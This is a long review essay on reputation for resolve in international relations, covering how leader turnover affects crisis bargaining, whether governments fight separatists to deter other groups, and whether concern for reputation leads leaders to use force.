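A clean record also has a disadvantage, which Wolford (2007) analysed in *The Turnover Trap* using a model of crisis bargaining. He assumed that successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, that only the leaders know how resolved they are, and that their chances of staying in office depend on how they bargain and how any fighting turns out.

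When a leader leaves, a rival loses much of what it had learned about the country. Amanda Licht describes the result in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*. Neither side wants a real conflict, but the rival takes risks because the new leader might be weak and make large concessions. The new leader fears having to make them, and so acts more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve would.

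This is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an irresolute new leader would lose 3 more by standing firm in a minor dispute than by yielding. If the leader yields, the rival learns the truth and extracts a concession worth 2 in every later dispute. A leader who expects only one more dispute will therefore yield, but one who expects five will stand firm, because yielding would lead to losses of 10.

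The rival learns nothing from a stand that even an irresolute leader would make. To find out which kind of leader it faces, the rival has to raise the tension until an irresolute leader would lose more than 10 by standing firm. The more disputes the two expect to have, the closer to war the rival has to push.

In *What's Up with the Heated Foreign Policy on the Korean Peninsula?*, Moore applies the argument to Korea in early 2013, when Park Geun-hye had just become president in the South and Kim Jong-un had led the North for little more than a year. Wolford thought both leaders had reason to raise tensions, but expected the tensions to subside once each side had learned enough about the other. Andrew Kydd objected in a comment on the post that a new leader who blames a conflict on mutual fear may try reassurance instead. Kim Dae-jung did so after becoming South Korea's president in 1998,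 and met the North's leader two years later.

Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, tested which changes of leader are dangerous, using disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. If rivals are testing newcomers, disputes should be most likely to escalate early in a leader's tenure. The researchers found this pattern for only two of the four kinds of new leader:

| | Inherits the predecessor's supporters | Comes from outside that group |
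|---|---|---|
| Democracy | No clear decline over time; rivals expect much the same decisions as before | Escalation becomes less likely over time; rivals know little about a leader who will probably serve a full term |
| Autocracy | Escalation becomes less likely over time; the leader is secure and has a free hand | No clear decline over time; the leader is busy with enemies at home and may soon fall |

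A change of policy could explain the danger from democratic outsiders, who often win office by promising one. It does not explain the danger from autocratic heirs well, so the danger from both groups favours the turnover model. The article's examples are less persuasive. Binghamton University mentions the insults that Trump and Kim Jong-un exchanged in 2017, but Kim had then been in power for more than five years. It also cites Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000 but proved his willingness to fight mainly in a civil war that began 11 years later.

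New leaders may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026), a study of ancient China, proposes a theory that emphasises the constraints new leaders face at home.

Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, found that disputes were especially likely to escalate to force soon after a change of leader or regime, and less likely as time passed, provided the parties could expect further disputes. This suggests that observers attach part of a country's record to its leader and part to the institutions that constrain the leader. A revolution could therefore erase some of what observers had learned about a country, even if its borders and interests stayed the same.

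### Separating the leader from the country

Historical cases seldom show how much of a reputation belongs to the leader and how much to the state. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used an experiment to separate the two. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Participants read that A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier crises with B, under either its current leader or the previous one. The researchers also varied the military balance and whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.

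If a country's record under its previous leader still has an effect, that reputation must belong to the country, or at least to something that outlasts a leader. If its record under the current leader has a larger effect, the difference belongs to the leader.

On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had done so before and at 35% if it had backed down. The gap of 45 points was about the same whether A was stronger or weaker than B. Much of it survived a change of leader:

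| Leader's control over foreign policy | Effect of the record under a new leader | Effect under the same leader | Share that survived the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 35 points | About 51 points | About 69% |
| Complete | 28 points | About 51 points | About 55% |

Renshon and colleagues had predicted that a leader's own record would matter more when the leader had more control. American officials reasoned similarly about Khrushchev, noting that he lacked Stalin's arbitrary power. Surprisingly, even leaders with very little control acquired a reputation of their own.

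If r is about 0.6, as these results would suggest, expected resistance after a retreat and a change of leader is 0.54 in the worked example, and the challenger with equal gains and losses is deterred. But every earlier crisis in the experiment was with the same opponent, so this value of r may not apply to countries that only watched.

A second experiment, in February 2015, used a more realistic story in which Iran had walked out of nuclear talks and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Expectations of Iranian resolve were 34 points higher if Iran had stood firm in the past. The leader's share was smaller than in the first experiment, at 5 points for a leader with little influence and 11 for a powerful one. Renshon and colleagues also report an effect of 38 points under a new leader, which is hard to reconcile with the lower overall figure. The exact division between Iran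 and its leader is therefore uncertain, but the experiment provides stronger evidence that both kinds of reputation exist.

### Early words and first impressions

Danielle Lupton gives leaders a larger role in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020). She argues that observers know least about a leader who has just taken office, so the leader's early statements and actions influence them most. In her account, a strong statement creates an expectation, later conduct confirms or undermines it, and the resulting impression is hard to change.

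Lupton tested this in experiments in which participants judged a foreign leader over several stages and chose which information to open. According to her chapter *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, early impressions of a leader's resolve predicted later ones. In another chapter, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, she reports that participants judged new leaders independently of their predecessors' actions. The state's reputation and its interest in the dispute still affected their judgements.

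This seems to conflict with Renshon and colleagues' results, where conduct under the previous leader had a large effect. The results may differ because their participants knew nothing about how the new leader had acted in a crisis, whereas Lupton's could learn what the new leader had said and done. If so, the record inherited from a previous leader may matter most until the new leader has established their own.

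Lupton also used translated Soviet documents to study how Khrushchev judged two American presidents. Dwight Eisenhower quickly gained a reputation for resolve, partly because Khrushchev remembered him as a commander in the Second World War. John F. Kennedy campaigned as a hard-liner but hesitated during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Kennedy thought he could convey his resolve over Berlin when he met Khrushchev in Vienna that June, but Khrushchev concluded that he lacked resolve. Khrushchev changed his mind only after Kennedy had repeatedly responded firmly.

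These cases challenge Press, who found that Western officials showed little interest in past conduct when they judged Moscow. But Khrushchev dropped his second Berlin deadline in October 1961, when he supposedly still thought Kennedy was weak. He could have been responding to American military preparations, as Press would expect.

Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, praise Lupton's evidence but raise several objections. Kathleen Powers suspects that Khrushchev noticed mainly what fitted his existing views. Khrushchev gave weight to Eisenhower's firmness over Taiwan but seemingly ignored his restraint over Iraq. When Eisenhower held back at a Geneva summit, Khrushchev credited Dulles with resolve instead.

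Powers also points out that many participants in the experiment never looked at what the leader did. Nearly 87% opened the leader's statements at the first stage, but only 60% opened information about behaviour at the second and 45% at the third. The experiment therefore measured the effect of behaviour only among participants who cared enough to look at it.

Brian Blankenship asks whether leaders who talk tough and then yield lose their reputation for resolve or for honesty. In Lupton's experiment, leaders who backed down after a strong statement still seemed more resolved than those who had made a weak statement, so if honesty did not matter, an irresolute leader might as well bluff. Lupton replies that leaders can acquire both reputations from the same act, and that Khrushchev distinguished Kennedy's lack of resolve from his lack of credibility.

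### What leaders do at home

A leader who has never faced an international crisis may already have a domestic record. Goldfien and colleagues calculate that the average country faced an international crisis once every 11 years after the Second World War, while the average leader has to respond to a domestic protest every 1.4 years.

In one model, a domestic choice reveals a leader's resolve if it meets two conditions. Standing firm has to involve losses similar to those of war, such as deaths or a risk to the leader's position. The issue also has to matter enough to the leader. A ruler trying to survive an uprising has little attention to spare for impressing foreign governments, so the response is more likely to be genuine. A choice that falls too far short on either condition reveals nothing in this model, however well it meets the other.

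They tested the argument in June 2021 with 1,878 participants, who read about leaders of an imaginary autocracy, Arcadia, and judged whether each would send warships in response to an American blockade. The figures show how much each choice raised the share expecting force, compared with the milder alternative:

| The leader's earlier choice | Increase in the share expecting force |
|---|---|
| Fought in an international crisis | 26 percentage points |
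| Ordered police to repress protesters violently | 24 |
| Took power in a coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise over a domestic policy | 7 |
| Went ahead with a controversial speech | About 2 |

In a smaller experiment about a future Chinese leader, repression had about two-thirds of the effect of standing firm in an earlier crisis. A leader who responded to terrorism by ordering police to burn down a village raised expectations of force more than one who ordered a lawful police campaign, so participants were probably judging ruthlessness as well as willingness to accept losses.

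Reagan's dismissal of the air traffic controllers most resembles the refusal to compromise. He risked public anger, since many Americans sympathised with the strikers and the strike reduced the number of flights, but he did not risk lives. By Goldfien and colleagues' results, the dismissal should have had a modest effect on his reputation. An aide to Tip O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, reported that Soviet officials were impressed, but this evidence is second-hand. Reagan was also building up American forces, which gave Soviet officials better reasons to think him resolute.

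Mild conduct at home can make a leader seem less willing to go to war. When Khrushchev began to dismantle Stalin's system, the American embassy in Moscow inferred that the new leaders understood a modern war would destroy the Soviet Union. He later made threats over Berlin, which seem to contradict that inference, but he never carried them out.

### Democracies and autocracies

There are reasonable arguments for expecting either democracies or autocracies to be more resolute. Audience costs should make democratic threats more believable, but voters also dislike casualties, and an opponent can watch a legislature argue over whether to fight. An autocrat can ignore more of this domestic pressure.

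Participants in the conjoint experiment judged democracies to be less resolved. Lupton found no such difference between democratic and non-democratic leaders, even though her participants understood the distinction. The designs may explain some of the disagreement, because the conjoint experiment showed participants the type of government, while Lupton's participants had to choose to look at such background information and often did not.

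The type of government may have a clearer effect on whose record observers use. Renshon and colleagues' theory implies that observers should judge a personal dictatorship mainly by its ruler's record, and a state run by a party or a parliament mainly by the state's past record. Whose record matters can also vary by issue within the same state. A president who can order air strikes alone but cannot set interest rates should have more of a personal reputation in security than in monetary policy.

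### Why a retreat can outlast the leader

If a reputation belongs even partly to the leader, a state that retreated should face fewer challenges after that leader leaves office. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's dispute records, challenges remained about as frequent as before. The experiments suggest one reason, which is that more than half of the effect remained after a change of leader. Clear retreats are also rare, so there could easily be too few cases to detect the part of the effect that disappears.

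The weaknesses that caused the retreat may also remain under a new president, who does not immediately get a better army or a more willing public. This could also help explain why Lupton's 2018 study found stronger effects for leaders than for states, since the severity of a response may depend more on temperament, while a retreat may expose limits that any successor would face.

Rivals' tests of new leaders could also hide a real fall in risk after a leader leaves. Suppose a retreat doubles a country's yearly risk of a challenge from 1% to 2%, and three-fifths of the increase remains after the leader leaves. The successor's risk would be 1.6%. If rivals testing the newcomer added 0.4 points, the risk would return to 2%, and the change of leader would appear to have made no difference. Researchers could check for this by comparing new leaders who inherited a retreat with equally new leaders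 who did not.

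## Does fighting one separatist group deter the next?

In the dispute records, a retreat did the most damage in later disputes that resembled the first. Separatist conflicts within one country are unusually similar, since the same government faces several groups with similar demands. Each group can also watch how the government treats the others. A reputation for resolve should therefore matter in these conflicts if it matters anywhere.

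Barbara Walter developed the main theory of how fighting one separatist group could deter the next. *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* (Bormann and Savun 2018) lists her four conditions for this to work. The government must expect further demands. The groups and their demands must be similar enough that one case is a guide to the next. The other groups must be able to see what the government did, and they must be unsure how resolved it is. When India created a state for Telugu speakers in 1953, for example, speakers of other languages could see what the government had conceded and ask for the same.

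The theory claims that governments fight separatists to deter other groups, and that fighting does deter them. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a government might fight for years to deter minorities that judge it by something other than its willingness to fight.

### Why a government might fight over poor land

Walter borrowed her argument from economics, where an established firm may start a price war with its first rival to keep others out of the market. She argues that a government facing many potential separatists likewise refuses the first group, even over land of little value, because a concession would encourage the others to make demands.

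Suppose that the first group wants land worth 2 to the government, and that fighting to keep it would cost 5. If no other group is waiting, the government should concede. Now suppose that n other groups are waiting, that a demand from any of them would cost the government 4, and that conceding to the first group makes each of the others 25 percentage points more likely to make a demand. The expected loss from conceding is then

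2 + n × 0.25 × 4 = 2 + n.

With two groups waiting, the government loses 4 by conceding and should still do so. With ten waiting, it loses 12 and should fight. The value of the land the others hold matters too. If each later demand would cost 8, two waiting groups would be enough to make fighting the better choice. (All these figures are invented.)

This argument runs into a problem that the economist Reinhard Selten called the chain-store paradox. When only one group is left, the government would rather lose 4 by conceding than 5 by fighting. If everybody knows this, the last group will make its demand whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last group then deters nobody, so the government should concede there as well, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first group. Walter's fourth condition avoids this result. If the groups think the government might be the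 kind that always prefers to fight, even a government that doesn't has a reason to fight so that it appears to be that kind.

Such imitation means that fighting one group reveals less about a government's resolve, just as a stand reveals less when a state expects more crises. The waiting groups may still stay quiet, because they can infer that a government with so many groups to deter would probably fight them too. They would then be responding more to its present interests, as Press would expect, than to its record.

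### Walter's evidence

*Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement if the country had many ethnic groups and if the land that might later be disputed was valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third.

Her other article from that year, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, looks at the same contest from the groups' side, using data on all ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000. Groups were more likely to seek self-determination if the government had given in to earlier separatists, or if it could expect few challengers after them. The second finding suggests that groups consider the government's future incentives as well as its past conduct.

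Walter counted the ethnic groups in a country to measure how many challengers its government might expect, assuming that any group might one day make a separatist claim. She scored each movement by the most it ever received: nothing, a reform that did not involve territory, territorial autonomy or independence. *SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel 2018), which presents a new data set on self-determination movements, reproduced her main result for 86 movements in 51 countries. By her estimate, a movement with a 41% chance of receiving some concession would have only about an 11% chance in an otherwise identical country with ten more ethnic groups. This estimate is large but imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero. Governments conceded less where potential challengers' land had more strategic value or held more of the population, but the land's economic value made no clear difference.

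Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) adds laboratory experiments and two case studies. She describes Indonesia as having many ethnic groups but few separatist demands, and the Philippines as the reverse. Indonesia has hundreds of ethnic groups, but Sambanis and colleagues counted only six active separatist movements there in 2012. Walter argues that Jakarta fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede. The Philippine government had fewer groups to deter, so by her theory minorities there had more reason to expect a settlement. Muslim rebels in Mindanao signed autonomy agreements in 1976 and 1996, and the 1987 constitution also promised autonomy to the peoples of the Cordillera highlands.

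Jakarta had other reasons to fight, however. Aceh had large gas fields, and in 1975 Indonesia's generals feared that a left-wing party would turn East Timor into a communist state. East Timor was also a poor precedent for the other provinces, since it had been a Portuguese colony and they had been Dutch, but many Acehnese treated it as one. Within three months of East Timor's vote for independence in August 1999, hundreds of thousands of people rallied in Aceh to demand their own referendum. This is uncertain evidence of a domino effect, because the fall of the dictator Suharto in 1998 had made protest safer throughout Indonesia.

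### Do governments fight in order to deter?

Sambanis and colleagues doubt Walter's answer because they disagree with her about what governments conceded. Of the 51 movements in both data sets, Walter recorded no accommodation for 59%, while Sambanis and colleagues found only 4% that had not received even a minimal concession. For example, India gave the Nagas their own state in 1963 and the Tripuris theirs in 1972, but Walter scored both groups as receiving nothing.

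Some of the gap comes from a broader definition of a concession. Sambanis and colleagues count promises that a government only partly kept, such as Mexico's 1996 agreement with its Mayan population, because other groups may respond to a settlement before anyone knows whether the government will honour it. They also count Eritrea's independence from Ethiopia, which followed the overthrow of the government that had fought to prevent it. Walter's theory is about governments that choose to give way, so Eritrea's independence looks more like a defeat than a concession. To allow for disagreement about what counts, Sambanis and colleagues also made a stricter coding that includes only major acts of devolution and reforms that governments carried out almost fully. Even under this coding, only 16% of the shared cases received nothing.

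The recoding was enough to remove Walter's result, although it could change only 35 of the 86 movements in her analysis. Sambanis and colleagues then tested the theory again on a random sample from their own list of 464 movements between 1945 and 2012. The last column below applies each estimate to a movement that starts with a 41% chance of receiving something:

| Data | Effect of one more ethnic group (ordered probit coefficient) | Standard error | Chance of a concession with ten more groups |
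|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's original data | −0.10 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Walter's movements, broad recoding | −0.04 | 0.04 | 27% |
| Walter's movements, strict recoding | −0.01 | 0.04 | 37% |
| New sample, broad coding | +0.02 | 0.03 | 49% |
| New sample, strict coding | +0.08 | 0.03 | 72% |

In the new sample, governments with more ethnic groups conceded at least as much as those with fewer, and under the strict coding they conceded more. Walter's result also relied heavily on India, the most diverse country in her sample and the source of almost a tenth of her cases. Without India, the effect is half as large and could easily be due to chance.

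The choice of movements also matters. About 55% of the movements in the list Walter used had turned violent, compared with 30% in the new data for the same years, mainly because the older list misses peaceful movements, many of them in Europe. A government may see a violent claim as a test of its resolve and a peaceful one as ordinary politics, so a sample with too many violent cases could exaggerate how often governments worry about precedent.

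These results are strong evidence against using the number of ethnic groups to predict concessions, but weaker evidence that governments ignore precedent, because a government may expect only a few of those groups to imitate a secession. Griffiths (2017) asks in *Who Counts?* why governments deny secession in some cases but not others. In earlier work he argued that a movement's success depends on how many other challengers already have their own administrative units. The Soviet Union broke up into its 15 union republics in 1991, but Russia later went to war to keep Chechnya, a republic within Russia. If a precedent applies only to units of the same administrative rank, Ukraine's departure set no precedent for Chechnya, but Chechnya's departure might have encouraged Tatarstan, another republic within Russia. Sambanis and colleagues counted provinces instead of ethnic groups and still found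 no support for Walter, but this count is also crude because most provinces never seek independence.

Fearon's selection problem could hide the effect too. If weak groups in very diverse countries stay quiet because they expect the government to fight, governments there will face mainly strong or determined movements, and may have to concede even if they care a great deal about deterrence.

Nilsson's *Turning Weakness into Strength* (2010) examined negotiated settlements for every pairing of a government and a rebel group in internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2003. Weak rebels were more likely to get a settlement when more parties were fighting. This seems to contradict Walter more directly, because a government worried about its reputation should be especially reluctant to reward weak rebels while others are watching. But the other parties in her data were already at war, so it was too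 late to deter them, and a government fighting several groups gains a lot by ending one of the wars. Her study also includes rebels who wanted to take over the whole state. It therefore provides little evidence about governments whose other minorities are still at peace.

Governments also fight separatists when they have nobody else to deter. The political scientist Ahsan Butt uses Israel as an example in *Peaceful and Violent Separatism in North America, Europe, and the Middle East*. No group other than the Palestinians would demand a state on land Israel controls, so concern about imitators cannot explain Israel's use of force. The number of potential separatist groups also cannot explain why India treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam during the same decades. Butt thinks a government's response depends mainly on how much a movement threatens the state's external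 security. His examples show that governments have other motives for fighting, which is consistent with Walter's argument. The examples would weaken her argument only if those motives also explained the cases she attributes to reputation, as they might in Indonesia.

### Do concessions lead other groups to rebel?

Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, tested the second claim with data on territorial concessions worldwide from 1989 to 2004. She considered whether a concession might spread conflict by inspiring groups at home and abroad, or by signaling that this particular government gives in. She found no evidence of either effect, within or across borders.

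Bormann and Savun agree that most concessions do not spread conflict, but argue that some do. They expect a group to imitate a rebellion only after seeing another group gain something by fighting, because rebellion is dangerous. Groups that already have autonomy or a share of power also have less reason to take the risk. They tested this on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013, counting a concession whenever a group gained regional autonomy or entered the central government. The outcome they measured was a new civil war over territory with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

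They assumed that the effect of a concession halves every three years. The table shows their estimates for the beginning of that period, converted from their regression coefficients:

| What another group received | Who was watching | Odds of starting a territorial war, compared with no concession |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, after fighting | Any group | 3.6 times as high |
| Autonomy, without fighting | Any group | No clear effect |
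| A share of central power, after fighting | Any group | 7 times as high |
| A share of central power, without fighting | Any group | No clear effect |
| Autonomy, after fighting | Groups with neither autonomy nor central power | 15 times as high |
| A share of central power, after fighting | Groups excluded from central power | 15 times as high |

New wars are rare, so even the largest of these figures means an increase of only two or three percentage points in the first year. A government facing ten excluded groups would still have reason to worry, since the risk applies to each of them. The contrast between concessions made with and without fighting is less certain than it appears in the table. For autonomy, the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant only under a lenient test.

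India illustrates the argument. In the 1950s Jawaharlal Nehru's government conceded new states to moderates who rejected violence, and more groups then asked for states of their own, mostly peacefully. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi negotiated with extremists to weaken her rivals, and armed movements spread in the north-east. A Bodo rebel leader said in 1989 that Delhi "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force". The timing does not fit perfectly, because the Mizos began an armed uprising in 1966, three years after the Nagas got a state through a deal between Delhi and Naga moderates. But other Nagas had been fighting for years, and the Mizos could have concluded that the fighting had helped.

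Bormann and Savun's distinction between violent and peaceful challengers cannot explain why Forsberg found no effect, because she also looked at concessions that followed armed rebellion. Part of the reason may be that she averaged over observing groups with and without grievances, while Walter's data came from a project that concentrated on minorities at risk of discrimination, who have more reason to rebel. The period also matters, because in Bormann and Savun's data autonomy concessions led to new wars mostly before 1990, and Forsberg's data begin in 1989. Walter's theory gives no obvious reason for the change. Governments granted autonomy less often after the Cold War, so there may have been too few cases to reveal an effect.

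Governments also choose which concessions to make. Suppose that in half of all countries a concession would make another rebellion 10 percentage points more likely, and in the other half it would have no effect. If governments can tell the difference, they might concede in 10% of the dangerous cases and 80% of the safe ones. The average increase after the concessions they actually make would be

(0.10 × 10 + 0.80 × 0) / 0.90 ≈ 1.1 points,

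although conceding everywhere would produce an average increase of 5. A researcher who found little effect might conclude that precedents hardly matter, when governments had been avoiding the dangerous ones. Forsberg's result is therefore compatible with the claim that governments fight in order to deter.

The opposite bias is also possible. A government may offer autonomy because the whole country is becoming restless, and other groups may then rebel for the same reasons that prompted the offer. Bormann and Savun still found their pattern when they compared each group with itself in different years. That comparison rules out permanent differences between groups as the explanation, but it does not rule out countrywide unrest.

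### Fighting, winning and then conceding

Even if concessions encourage rebellion, fighting may not prevent it. Bormann and Savun compare groups that saw a concession with groups that did not, and the second category includes groups whose governments had won wars, ignored petitions or never been challenged. Walter's finding that refusal led to fewer later challenges is more relevant, but a government strong enough to refuse one group may deter the next by its strength alone.

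The outcomes of earlier wars provide a more direct test. In Bormann and Savun's data, other groups seemed less likely to rebel after a government victory, but in almost every version of the analysis this could have been due to chance. The risk of another group rebelling rose strongly when a government defeated a group and then gave it autonomy. Governments do this to reduce grievances and keep the defeated group from fighting again, but other groups learn that even a losing rebellion can win concessions. Surprisingly, rebel victories made further rebellions less likely, possibly because the winners joined the government and brought experienced fighters with them.

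A long war also uses up soldiers and money that the government may need against the next group. The odds that a further group would start a territorial war were about twice as high for each additional armed conflict the government had fought in the previous year. Some countries have conditions that produce several wars at once, so the first war did not necessarily cause the next. If it did, the calculation in the earlier example changes. Suppose that fighting the first group makes each of the n waiting groups 10 percentage points more likely to act while the army is busy. The government then loses 5 + 0.4n by fighting, instead of 5, and fighting is the better choice only if more than five groups are waiting, instead of more than three.

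The number of ethnic groups in a country seems to discourage rebellion more reliably than a government's record of fighting does. Doubling the number of groups reduced the odds that any one of them would start a territorial war by about 80%, after allowing for the group's size. Walter's theory predicts this, since each group should expect a government with many potential challengers to resist. But groups in very diverse countries may also find it harder to organise a war. The result is difficult to reconcile with Sambanis and colleagues' finding that governments with many potential challengers concede at least as readily as others. If both are right, minorities may be deterred because they overestimate how much the government would resist, or peaceful movements may be getting concessions without having to rebel.

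Evidence for both of Walter's claims comes from a related setting, in which states support rebels of their own ethnicity in neighbouring countries. Arthur Silve argues that a state does this partly to show other governments that it will protect its ethnic kin. In more than 280,000 yearly observations, states with more ethnic kin groups in nearby countries were more likely to support a rebellion, which suggests that they were investing in a reputation. Groups with a potential protector abroad also had more political power in their own countries, which suggests that the investment worked. However, the governments of those countries were watching how a foreign state treated their neighbours, and that state's army could threaten them directly in a way that a separatist minority usually cannot.

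Bormann and Savun's results imply that, for a government answering a first demand, how a war would probably end matters as much as how many other groups are watching. If the government expects to win and concede nothing afterwards, fighting may deter others, though the evidence for this is weak. If it expects to fight for some years and then grant autonomy, it would do better to grant it at the start. Peaceful concessions may bring more peaceful demands, but Bormann and Savun found no sign that they bring more wars. The choice is harder when the group has already taken up arms, because any concession then rewards violence. In *Reputation and Restraint*, Kalin, Pearson and Lounsbery (2026) study a version of this problem, namely when governments negotiate with terrorist groups in civil conflicts.

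## Do concerns about reputation cause wars?

A government can fight one separatist group to deter others, even if none of the others would have rebelled. Leaders who worry about their country's reputation might likewise go to war with another state, whether or not foreign observers judge countries by their past conduct. Such wars could still be necessary, because the worry may be justified. But fighting may not protect the country's reputation, because a war can leave the country less willing to fight again.

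Leaders give reputation as a reason for war. In 431 BC Pericles persuaded the Athenians to reject a minor Spartan demand by arguing that if they gave way out of fear, they would soon face a larger one. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe 2012) cites Richard Ned Lebow's study of 94 wars, 73 of which he judged to be motivated mainly by standing or revenge. This is weak evidence that concerns about reputation cause wars. Standing, a state's rank among others, is broader than a reputation for resolve, and a list of wars leaves out disputes in which leaders cared just as much about standing but settled peacefully.

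### Presidents from a culture of honour

A better test needs leaders who care more about reputation for reasons unrelated to the crises they face. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey 2016) uses American presidents raised in the South. Historians and psychologists describe the white South as a culture of honour, in which a man must answer insults and threats, violently if necessary, to keep other people's respect. Such cultures tend to arise where property is easy to steal and the authorities are weak, as among herders, because thieves avoid a man known to fight for his animals. The attitudes can long outlast those conditions. In experiments by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, insults upset Southerners more than other Americans, and the Southerners then behaved more aggressively.

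Dafoe and Caughey classified 11 presidents as Southern, from James Madison to George W. Bush. They compared the 64 militarised disputes that the United States had with a single opponent under these presidents with 128 under the others, between 1816 and 2001. The last column gives the probability of so large a difference if upbringing had no effect, from an earlier version of the study in Dafoe's dissertation:

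| | Under Southern presidents, compared with others | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| American use of force | Nearly twice as likely | 0.032 |
| Length of the dispute | Almost twice as long | 0.083 |
| American victory | Nearly three times as likely | 0.045 |

One president may handle many disputes in the same way, so the 192 disputes provide much less evidence than 192 independent cases would. To allow for this, the researchers kept each president's disputes together and repeatedly shuffled the label "Southern" among the 34 presidents. With all three outcomes combined, only 3% of the shuffles supported the theory as strongly as the real data did.

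Southern and other presidents got into disputes equally often, about 1.6 times a year. This fits Dafoe and Caughey's model, in which concern for reputation matters once a dispute has put a leader's resolve in question. But the study is not direct evidence about the causes of war, because Southern presidents used force more readily in disputes they were already in, and most uses of force fall well short of war.

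*Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy*, a review in Chicago Policy Review, considers 11 presidents too few for a general conclusion. Dafoe's dissertation reports 96 versions of the analysis, which differ in the control variables, the kinds of dispute, the statistical method and the classification of Bush and Harry Truman, which was ambiguous. In half of them, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 6.7% or more, and for disputes with a single opponent it ranged from 1.5% to 15.3%. These tests counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to get a low probability.

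The comparisons that control for other influences depend on even fewer people. In the version with the most controls, only seven non-Southerners served as matches for the 11 Southerners. Martin Van Buren was the match for three of them. John F. Kennedy was the match for both Lyndon Johnson and Jimmy Carter, so anything unusual about his presidency would distort two comparisons. Bill Clinton's match was Franklin Roosevelt, who led the country through a world war.

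There are also reasons to take the result seriously. Voters seldom choose a president for his foreign policy, and three of the Southerners took office only because their predecessor had died, so Southerners probably did not come to power when wars were especially likely. Dafoe and Caughey also considered whether other Southern traits could explain the result. Racial prejudice is a poor explanation, because non-white opponents made up a slightly larger share of the non-Southerners' disputes. They argue that a taste for fighting should have led Southerners into more disputes, which did not happen. This argument is weaker, since a president who likes fighting might start no more disputes than anyone else and still be quicker to use force in them.

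In the same dissertation, Dafoe compared leaders from many countries with themselves at different points in their time in office. His theory predicts that new leaders care most about reputation, because they have not yet established one and expect to use it for longer. He found that leaders' conduct in disputes changed over time as the theory predicted. This comparison avoids the problem of Southerners differing from other people in many ways. But Wolford's model, in which rivals test newcomers, also predicts more trouble early in a leader's tenure, so Dafoe relied on further tests to distinguish the two explanations.

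### Leaders who watch their image

Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), traces concern for reputation to personality. Psychologists use the term self-monitoring for how closely people watch and adjust the impression they make on others. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders high in self-monitoring are more willing to fight for a reputation for resolve, because they care more about how others see them. She supports this with surveys, historians' ratings of presidents, and archival studies of Carter, whom she describes as a low self-monitor, and Ronald Reagan and Clinton, whom she describes as high ones. In 1978, when Cuban troops were fighting for Ethiopia, Carter's national security adviser wanted to send an aircraft carrier to the region as a show of resolve, but Carter declined.

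Yarhi-Milo's measure and Dafoe and Caughey's agree about Clinton but disagree about Carter, who grew up in Georgia, and Reagan, who grew up in Illinois. Both could still be right on average, if upbringing and personality each have some influence. But Dafoe and Caughey have so few Southern presidents that even one who cared little about his reputation would affect their result. The historians who rated presidents for Yarhi-Milo knew how each had behaved in crises, and this may have coloured their view of his personality.

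Leaders also have to consider voters, who disagree about what harms a country's reputation. Brutger and Kertzer (2018), in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what people mean when they worry about their country's reputation. Hawks and doves were equally concerned about it, but hawks worried that their country would look inconsistent, while doves worried that it would look belligerent and too ready to intervene abroad. A president who threatens war will therefore embarrass the hawks by backing down or the doves by carrying out the threat. Concern for reputation pushes a leader towards war only if the leader shares the hawks' view or depends on their support.

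### Fighting to repair a reputation

Clare and Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, a state that has backed down may start the next dispute itself, which they explain as an attempt to repair its reputation. A simpler explanation is that the state still wants what it failed to get the first time. Their argument about multiple rivals helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a state with more rivals has more states to impress but no stronger claim to what it lost. Knowing how often such states start the new dispute with a different rival, over a different issue, would also help.

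The *Mayaguez* incident of May 1975 was that kind of quarrel, although Cambodia began it by seizing the ship. President Ford wanted to show resolve after the fall of Saigon. Marines attacked an island where they expected to find the crew, while American aircraft bombed the mainland. The crew of about 40 were elsewhere, and the Cambodians released them during the fighting. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash during the preparations.

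Reputation was not Ford's only motive. North Korea had captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968 and held its crew for 11 months, so he had reason to act fast regardless of what foreign governments thought of him. Concern for reputation probably explains the scale of the operation and the impatience with diplomacy better than it explains the decision to rescue the crew.

In October 1993, after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu, President Clinton sent reinforcements to Somalia. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) quotes his warning that leaving at once would make it "open season on Americans". In the same speech, he promised that the troops would be home within six months. He delayed the withdrawal to make it look less like a retreat, but bin Laden still mocked it.

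### When a stand can be worth it

Leaders who fight for reputation may have good reason to. The United States won more of its disputes under Southern presidents than under other presidents, so the Southerners' concern for reputation may have benefited the country. It is unknown whether the victories were worth the extra fighting, because the dispute records contained too few deaths for Dafoe and Caughey to compare casualties.

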